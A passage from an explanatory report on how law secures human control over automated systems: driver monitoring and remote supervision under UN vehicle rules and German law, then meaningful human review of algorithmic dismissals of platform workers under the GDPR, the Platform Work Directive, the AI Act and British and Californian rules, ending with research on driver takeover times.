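UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It assumes that these systems never replace the driver, who therefore remains responsible for the vehicle. The manufacturer must make sure that the driver keeps supervising the car, even though supervision rarely seems necessary.

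The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In the regulation's original version, the longest permitted sequence for a driver who looks away, at more than 10 km/h, runs as follows:

- after 5 seconds, the car asks the driver to look at the road;
- within 3 more seconds, it repeats the request more intensely, with a sound or vibration;
- within another 5 seconds, it tells the driver to take control immediately, without assistance;
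- no later than 10 seconds after the warnings first intensified, it starts to bring itself to a safe stop.

A driver can therefore look away for up to eighteen seconds before the car must begin to stop. At 100 km/h, the car travels 500 metres in that time. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, the sequence takes up to twenty-five seconds, or thirty if the car can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. Manufacturers may skip stages or start at a later one.

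Some of the details close loopholes. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as looking at the road, and a glance back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count. The manufacturer must also have a way of dealing with drivers who keep looking away briefly. If the car has to stop itself more than once because the driver isn't responding, the system must stay off until the next restart.

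UNECE concedes that this monitoring cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement". A driver may look straight ahead with both hands on the wheel while thinking about work. Cars are probably the best test so far of whether a rule can require the "mindful" control that Holland Michel wanted over weapons. A rule can require open eyes and a hand on the wheel, which are useful signs of attention but don't guarantee it.

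The driver has more power to override the system than under Regulation 157. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, and the driver's input takes priority during an override. The force needed to override the steering may not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed-control assistance stays off until the driver takes a separate action to restore it.

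Other requirements are meant to help drivers understand the system. The car must show whether the system is active, warn when it is approaching its limits, and make its displays easy to distinguish from those of any automated driving system in the same vehicle. The manufacturer must provide free, non-technical material about what the system can and cannot do, and may not describe it in a misleading way. According to the regulation, nobody can guarantee that drivers read or understand this material. Drivers' mistaken beliefs about these systems are a persistent problem.

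#### What silence means

The rules for manoeuvres such as lane changes show most clearly how the driver's role can shrink. The regulation distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, the driver commands the manoeuvre. In the second, the car proposes it and must not go ahead unless the driver confirms. In the third, the car begins the manoeuvre by itself after giving the driver notice, where possible at least three seconds before. The car doesn't need a response in this third arrangement, which puts the driver on the loop, although every one of these cars is at level 2.

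The original regulation named system-initiated manoeuvres but left most of their detailed provisions blank. The first major set of amendments filled in these provisions and allowed some systems to omit requests to put hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025).

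A second set followed in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records a January meeting at which Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each new version added uses rather than correcting safety defects, and the chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. These replies suggest that regulators were expanding what drivers may do with little evidence of how drivers had coped so far.

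GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a further extension, proposed in April, that would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel. China objected that this category didn't fit its classification of roads. The working party amended the proposal in May and sent it to a vote scheduled for November 2026.

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave provisional national approval to Tesla's FSD (Supervised), according to its Finnish counterpart Traficom (2026), which was deciding whether to accept the system in Finland. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the system takes over more driving tasks than other assistance systems but is at least as safe, because it monitors the driver strictly and continuously. RDW tested the system for more than eighteen months, so it did not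 rely only on the manufacturer's claims. Still, its safety argument depends on monitoring that can track where drivers are looking but can't tell what they are thinking about. RDW has since approved a new name for the in-car display and the manual, "Tesla Assisted Driving", which describes a level 2 system much more accurately than "Full Self-Driving" does.

### The global regulation on automated driving systems

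Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on certain roads. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including those in vehicles with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, states that members of the 1998 agreement must start their own process for adopting all or part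 of the text, or explain in writing why they cannot.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, within about a month.

The rules use a different method from Regulation 157. They rely more on a documented argument that the system is safe (the "safety case"), the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It would be hard to design fixed tests that cover everything that can happen on a city street. The drawback is that much of the check on human control becomes a check on the manufacturer's reasoning.

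*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of automated function. The first needs a "fallback user" who can resume driving, and the car must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If the person is missing or doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a safe and controlled state. The second works without a fallback user, so the rules don't require anyone in the vehicle to be ready to drive.

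These rules cover traceability in more detail than Regulation 157 does. Vehicles must store data about safety-related events, and manufacturers must report how the systems perform after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, late changes to the global technical regulation include a duty to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators would then know what was in front of the car as well as who was driving it.

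### Supervising a car from somewhere else

When the driver's seat is empty, a person in a control room may still have a role in the journey. Germany defined that role in its Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which amended the Road Traffic Act. The law allows driverless vehicles in operating areas that the state authorities have approved, provided each vehicle has "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*). The supervisor must be a natural person, who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise manoeuvres but does not drive it.

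Suppose a driverless shuttle comes to a fallen branch and can get past only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle may not break the traffic rule by itself, so it stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor may authorise the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic. Once it is authorised, the shuttle does the steering and braking. The shuttle must not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies if it would endanger people.

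The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when it signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers after it enters a minimal risk condition. The law requires the vehicle to request intervention early enough for the supervisor to respond, and to stop by itself if the radio link fails. It doesn't require constant watching or limit how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee. The vehicle's owner must store data about each intervention. A 2022 ordinance also required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, which is far more than any country requires of a driver.

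American robotaxi companies have adopted a similar division of work through commercial practice. Waymo, which operates the largest American service, says that its remote staff answer questions from the vehicles and can suggest a path, such as one around a lorry blocking a street. The vehicle's software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Its former competitor Cruise reported in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, that the vehicles requested help every four or five miles, and that assistants answered 98% of requests within three seconds.

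With one remote assistant for every 43 cars, nobody is watching most of the fleet most of the time. The assistant learns of a problem only if the car detects it and sends a request. That works for a blocked street, where the car can wait, but the assistant can do nothing about a pedestrian the software has failed to detect. Remote assistance therefore adds human judgment almost only when the software detects that it needs help.

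International rules barely cover this work so far. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts nineteen references to remote activity in Regulation 185, which defines only "remote termination". A proposed official guide, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains "remote intervention" as support for tactical functions while the system continues to perform the entire driving task. This explanation is hard to follow because Regulation 171 counts tactical functions, such as planning a manoeuvre, as part of the driving task. If a person has to help with them, the system isn't performing the entire task in any ordinary sense.

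National definitions are clearer about what the remote person does. The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, an Australian consultation, describes an assistant who plots a route around an obstacle or confirms one that the system has suggested. France separates the operator who intervenes remotely from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry. The operator must also hold a driving licence for that category of vehicle. Under the French arrangement, an investigator can question two people, each with a defined task.

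### From steering to setting limits

Measured against the four criteria, the rules ask for less and less continuous action as automation increases.

| Criterion | Regulation 171 (level 2) | Regulation 157 (level 3) | Global rules (level 3 and above) | German technical supervision (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Driver must be ready at every moment | Ten seconds before the car begins to stop, except in a severe failure | Car checks readiness before a handover | Car asks with time in reserve and can wait |
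| Understanding | The road, the system's status and its limits | That the car is asking, and how to take over | Manufacturer must show that interactions with users are safe | Data good enough to judge a manoeuvre |
| Veto | Driver can override or switch off at any time | Driver can override, but the car may suppress a dangerous input | "Remote termination" defined; other remote roles undefined | Supervisor can deactivate the vehicle or withhold approval |
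| Traceability | Driver stays responsible; manufacturer monitors crashes | Record of who was driving, and when | Event data, safety case and reports after sale | A natural person, with stored data on interventions |

A level 2 driver controls the car's path from moment to moment. At level 3, the person decides when to activate the system and responds to its requests. Under German rules, a supervisor approves exceptions, while other people have decided beforehand where and in what conditions the vehicle may drive. The American directive on weapons similarly shifts human judgment from the individual shot to the limits of the mission.

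Two terms from *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* help describe this change. *Direct* control concerns how far a system depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it, and *indirect* control concerns how far people can trust its performance. When the paper appeared in 2020, the US Department of Transportation's guidance no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver, while the Pentagon still required its weapons to allow for human judgment. The global driving rules go further towards indirect control. For a vehicle with no fallback user, they rely mostly on evidence that the manufacturer assembles before the journey and on monitoring afterwards.

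### The Delft approach: control by people who are not in the car

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to determine whether indirect control still counts as meaningful in traffic. Calvert and colleagues start from crashes in which a driver had working controls and a legal duty to use them, but could not realistically have done so in time. They call this a gap in control and argue that designers should look for it across the whole system of people, vehicles and roads. An outcome might trace back to the driver, a designer or an employee in a back-up control centre.

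Their method, called Operational Process Design, divides automated driving into subsystems and identifies who can influence each one, how closely, and by what means. Calvert describes two kinds of updating. *Proximal* updating happens close to the driving, as drivers gain experience and training or the vehicle's software learns. *Distal* updating happens further away, when designers, regulators or society deliberately change what the system should do. For example, if several cars misread the same lane closure, an engineer can alter the software, a regulator can exclude roadworks from the operational design domain, and a road authority can change its signs. Together, these changes affect how later cars behave, even though none of the people making them could have steered the cars that misread the closure.

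The group has also tried to measure control with a "cascade" model, which estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and combines the results into a score for tracing. Designers can use the score to compare two versions of a car, which they could not do with the philosophical theory alone. The score could also mislead them, because several people with a little influence each might produce a fairly high total even though no single person meets the tracing condition.

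Other forms of transport give some reason to look beyond the person at the controls. Calvert and colleagues attribute aviation's safety record partly to gradual automation, training, and systematic reporting of every incident. The two Boeing Max crashes, which killed 346 people, had causes that no pilot could have fixed in flight: faulty sensors, poor design and testing, and a control system that the pilots didn't know was installed. Research from 2013 and 2014 put the accident rate of uncrewed, remotely controlled aircraft at about a hundred times that of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of badly designed control systems and interfaces. On ships with automatic positioning, operators described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", with many alarms sounding together when something went wrong.

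Those findings are directly relevant to the robotaxi control room, where one person is responsible for dozens of cars through a screen. Only the company's designers could improve the interface, and only the company or a regulator could limit the number of cars per person. Once Regulation 185 takes effect, manufacturers' reports from the road should give regulators some of the information they need to make such distal changes.

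## When does a decision about a worker count as made by a human?

Rules on weapons and cars specify in advance what a person must be able to do while a machine is working. Under data-protection law, the question of human control usually arises after a decision has been made. For example, if a company blocks a driver's account and the driver complains, a court has to work out whether a person or only a program made the decision. The main legal restriction covers decisions that software makes alone, so it doesn't apply if the company can show real human involvement.

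Most of the cases so far concern work that people find through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union do such work. The companies that run these apps rely heavily on software that assigns, monitors, rates, pays, disciplines or dismisses workers, which is known as algorithmic management.

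### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to dismiss a worker does both. Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice treat the right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the worker doesn't object.

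The rule has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A human can therefore be involved at two points. Article 22 does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved before the decision is made. Under its exceptions for contracts and consent, a human becomes involved only afterwards, when the worker asks.

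The Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in guidelines it revised in February 2018 that token human involvement doesn't count. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by hiring someone to press "confirm". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data.

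A manager who sees only a name and a score would probably fail this test, even with full authority to reject the software's proposal to dismiss a worker, because the screen doesn't show all the relevant data. The law would then treat the dismissal as a decision made by the software alone.

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tried to make the test more concrete. It published a draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, in March 2025 and final guidance that July. The draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to do so when warranted. The final version also requires them to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The second requirement is more demanding. A reviewer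 who only rechecks the software's data may find a miscalculation, but won't learn that a driver took a strange route because the police had closed a road.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The best known concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber's messages to three of the drivers gave no specifics about the allegations. Uber told all four that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts.

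Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity, and two members of its operational risk team then confirmed or ruled out fraud. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances first, besides the software's information. On paper, this comes close to what the regulators' guidelines require, and the district court had accepted it in 2021.

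The appeal court ruled that the decisions about the three drivers who had received no specifics were solely automated, and that Uber had therefore broken Article 22. It found that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The reviewers worked in an office in Krakow, and Uber had not made their qualifications clear, according to the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms involving automated systems. The court concluded that the employees' involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023).

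The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber had told him in a message what behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him beforehand. The court thought these facts made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is good evidence of human involvement because it shows that a person did something the software couldn't, and it may bring out facts that the data don't contain. It doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome, so the court's standard for this driver was fairly lenient. The ruling also depended on what Uber could show, so the judges could hardly have distinguished a conscientious reviewer in Krakow who left no record from one who approved every file in seconds. Companies that want their reviewers to count now have a strong reason to document their work.

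The other two cases concerned drivers' access to their data, but to decide them the court had to say which of the companies' processes were automated decisions. WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* lists what the drivers wanted to know about at each company. At Uber, they asked about the system that matches drivers with passengers, the one that sets prices in advance, and the calculation of average ratings. At Ola, they asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides.

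In 2021 the district court had found that Ola made certain deductions from drivers' pay without human involvement. The drivers' lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, no court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22 before. The appeal court also treated ride allocation, pricing, ratings and the fraud scores as automated decisions. It rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about them. Uber didn't fully comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023.

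#### The 2026 fine

The AP later fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over similar deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings.

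The size of the fine shows how seriously regulators now take Article 22. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. But the decision doesn't help much in determining how much human involvement is enough, because the AP found none. Uber replied that its policies include human review, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The company has stopped the practices and appealed, and there was no final court decision as of October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

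#### Decisions too small for a reviewer

A pending Dutch case could extend Article 22 well beyond dismissals. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation is bringing a collective claim over how Uber's software assigns rides to drivers and sets their pay for each one. The foundation argues that both are solely automated decisions and that no exception applies.

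Each ride offer is worth only a few euros, but together the offers make up a driver's whole income, so the claim that they affect drivers significantly is reasonable. A remedy is harder to see, because although Uber could hire enough people to review every permanent deactivation, nobody could meaningfully review each fare while a passenger waits. If the foundation wins, people might have to control the rules that set fares, much as they set the limits of a weapon's mission or a car's operational design domain.

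### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered another way of avoiding Article 22, in which one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend.

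The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The person would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank probably wouldn't know how the agency had arrived at the score.

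The case was about credit, but the reasoning fits employment well. A firm might sell employers a reliability score for job applicants, or a "risk of misconduct" score for current staff. If managers nearly always follow the score, the firm can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that a manager signed the decision letter. The Amsterdam court had reached a similar result for Ola's fraud scores eight months earlier, although Ola both calculated and used those scores.

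The Court of Justice didn't specify how strongly the other party must rely on the score. A high rate of agreement suggests strong reliance, but managers could also agree with a score because they checked it carefully and found it accurate. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to know what else the managers looked at and what they decided when that evidence contradicted the score.

### The Platform Work Directive

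Workers lose most of Article 22's protection once a company properly involves a human in the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), reduces this problem for people who work through apps. Most of its rules on algorithms cover decisions that software has "taken or supported", so they still apply when a person makes the final decision with the software's help. They also protect self-employed people, with a few exceptions.

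Article 5 presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process certain data, even with human review. This includes data on a worker's emotional state, private conversations or likelihood of joining a union. Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for blocking an account or refusing payment.

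#### Article 10: oversight

Article 10 deals with the people who oversee the software. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how individual decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent further such decisions, which may mean modifying the system or no longer using it. An evaluation of thousands of decisions could reveal that the software blocks older drivers more often, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time could hardly discover.

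The platform must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to do this work, including the power to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. They need this protection because the platform pays their salaries and loses money if they reinstate many drivers. The American weapons directive and the UN driving regulations have no comparable protection.

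Finally, under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally detrimental. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or contracts. It also covers temporary suspensions, so a platform couldn't let its software block a driver on suspicion of fraud and investigate the next day. But Article 10 doesn't define when a human has "taken" a decision. National courts will probably have to apply the Article 22 test, because otherwise platforms could satisfy the rule with the kind of review that failed in Amsterdam.

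#### Article 11: reasons and review

Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and must have access to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The vague messages that Uber sent to three of the Amsterdam drivers would not have met this requirement.

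The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction isn't possible. Read literally, the correction period starts on the day of the decision, so a worker who takes a week to complain could receive a timely reply a week after the correction deadline. Article 11 also doesn't apply to workers who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which could exclude some self-employed people whom the chapter otherwise protects.

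The remaining provisions mostly help workers use these rights. Under Article 13, workers' representatives can bring in an expert when a platform plans to introduce or substantially change such a system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert. Article 21 lets courts order platforms to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. Articles 22 and 23 protect workers from retaliation and dismissal if they complain. Under Article 24, data-protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithms where they concern data protection, and can impose fines up to the same maximum as under the GDPR.

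#### Who has complied

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444 that draws on EUobserver's survey. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

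Some of the largest countries are far behind. France's labour minister had said in advance that the country would miss the deadline, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published draft legislation by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had called on the federal government to present a bill. They would also welcome a ban on subcontracting in food delivery. A rider who works for a subcontractor may take instructions from one company's app but be formally employed by another, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a dismissal.

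Unions also warn that some countries plan to use the change to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid reason for reducing the protection workers already have.

The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country writes it into national law. The GDPR is a regulation and applies directly, so a courier in Berlin can invoke Article 22 today, but not the directive's stronger rule that a human must take every decision to suspend an account. The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers.

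### The AI Act: oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of workplaces. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Two of its articles concern the human overseer.

Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Like the main rule of the American weapons directive, Article 14 governs a system's design, not its use.

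Article 26 requires employers who use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also monitor how the systems work, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before starting to use a system.

The AI Act doesn't require a human to make the final decision to dismiss anyone. An employer could comply with Article 26 of the Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if its trained overseer supervised the system in general but never looked at the individual case. The two laws fit together reasonably well in another respect, because a reviewer can hardly be competent to change a decision if the software shows only a score. The AP's draft guidance draws on Article 14 of the AI Act for this reason.

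None of these duties applies to employment systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can also specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

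The larger change is that British data-protection law now generally allows software to make significant decisions alone, unless they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records or union membership. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under these rules, a human may become involved only after a worker has lost their job, though dismissal law still applies to employees.

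Reviewing decisions only after a worker complains lets reviewers concentrate on disputed cases, and the complaint gives them information that the software lacked. But it harms workers whom the software has wrongly accused. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own reports and covers only one American state. Still, if the true share of deactivated workers who are later cleared is anywhere near half, many people lose income over accusations that a reviewer might have dismissed beforehand.

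The EU may move closer to the British position. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would explicitly allow a company to let software decide alone even where a human could have made the decision. This would make the exception for contracts easier to use, but wouldn't affect the Platform Work Directive's rule on suspensions and dismissals.

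California's privacy agency has written the most precise definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They cover hiring, pay, the allocation of work, promotion, suspension and dismissal. A business has human involvement only if the reviewer:

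- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is very close to the European regulators' test, but usefully adds that the reviewer must know what the output means. A manager who thinks a fraud score of 70 means a 70% chance of fraud, when it only ranks the driver above 70% of others, would fail the first condition.

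Making a decision without human involvement has much weaker legal consequences in California than in Europe. A Californian business may still let software dismiss workers, but it has to notify them before using the technology, answer requests for information and, in principle, let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if workers can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

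California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 with Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other evidence, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or witness interviews. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were too broad and its notice requirements too unfocused. The bill's author introduced a revised version, Senate Bill 947, in 2026.

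The list of evidence in Senate Bill 7 was one of its better ideas, because an inspector can check fairly easily whether a reviewer opened the personnel file. A phrase like "all relevant data" can mean almost anything, so compliance with it is harder to check.

### The worker is not the one in control

The rules overlap most on the reviewer's authority and least on timing.

| Criterion | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | Britain | California |
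|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; no minimum time | Human decides before a suspension; reply to a complaint within two weeks | Overseer can interrupt the system; no minimum time | Human may come in after the decision | Before the decision, or on appeal; no minimum time |
| Understanding | Competence and all relevant data | Competence and training | Capacities, limits and correct interpretation of the output | "Meaningful" involvement, with no detailed list | Ability to interpret the output, plus other relevant information |
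| Veto | Authority to change the decision | Power to override; only humans suspend or dismiss | Power to override, reverse or stop | Human intervention on request | Authority to change the decision |
| Traceability | Company must be able to show what the reviewer did | Written reasons, contact person, regular evaluations | Assigned overseers and logs | Information about the decision | Notice beforehand and information on request |

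None of these rules sets a minimum time for considering a file. The deadlines in the Platform Work Directive limit how long a worker has to wait, but a platform with too few reviewers might meet the two-week deadline by giving each complaint less attention. The requirement for sufficient staff should make this harder.

In these cases the overseer is a manager or reviewer who works for the company, and the worker is the person the rules protect. Under data-protection law, the company is the "controller" because it decides why and how to process the data. The worker has rights to reasons, a hearing and a review, but can't veto the decision, because the company's own staff decide whether the complaint succeeds.

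A driver who supervises a car has a strong incentive to stay attentive, because they could be hurt in a crash. A reviewer in Krakow has no such incentive, because they lose nothing when a driver in London wrongly loses an account. Labour law is meant to create one by letting the worker challenge the reviewer and making the company pay if the review was a sham. This works only if workers know they can complain. Nearly two in five of the Dutch residents surveyed by the AP in 2026 didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land.

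## How much time does a person need to step in?

Rules in all three fields depend on a person being able to step in, but few of them specify how long that takes. Regulation 157 includes a ten-second figure, but this is the minimum time the car must normally wait after asking the driver to take over before it starts bringing itself to a stop.

Stepping in has four parts: noticing that something needs attention, regaining awareness of the situation, deciding what to do, and acting.

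| Interval | Driver | Air-defence crew | Reviewer of dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the alarm or sees the hazard | Sees a new symbol on the screen | Opens the file |
| Regaining awareness | Finds the hazard and the cars around it | Works out what the object is and whose it is | Learns what happened and what the score leaves out |
| Deciding | Brake, swerve or carry on | Fire, hold or ask headquarters | Dismiss, reject or ask the worker |
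| Acting | Moves the pedals and wheel | Launches or blocks a launch | Signs the decision or sends it back |

The intervals can overlap, so adding them up doesn't give the total. For example, a startled driver may brake before knowing what the alarm is about. Researchers can also time some intervals much more easily than others, because they can see a hand move but can't see whether the driver has understood what is happening on the road.

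### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself, and often has something else to do, such as reading or texting. Then an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure the time until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

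Takeover time depends heavily on what the driver is doing beforehand. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while looking at a screen with free hands added only about 0.3 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that practice helps. In a few studies that compared types of alarm, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal.

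Drivers also took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had a larger time budget, meaning the time before the car reaches its limit. In one experiment with a sixty-second countdown, drivers took almost twenty seconds on average. They could probably have taken over much faster but had no reason to. Takeover times therefore depend on both how fast drivers can take over and how fast they choose to, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

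Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They noted that most earlier research gave drivers very little time to take over, although planned handovers, such as when leaving a motorway, should be more common. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control.

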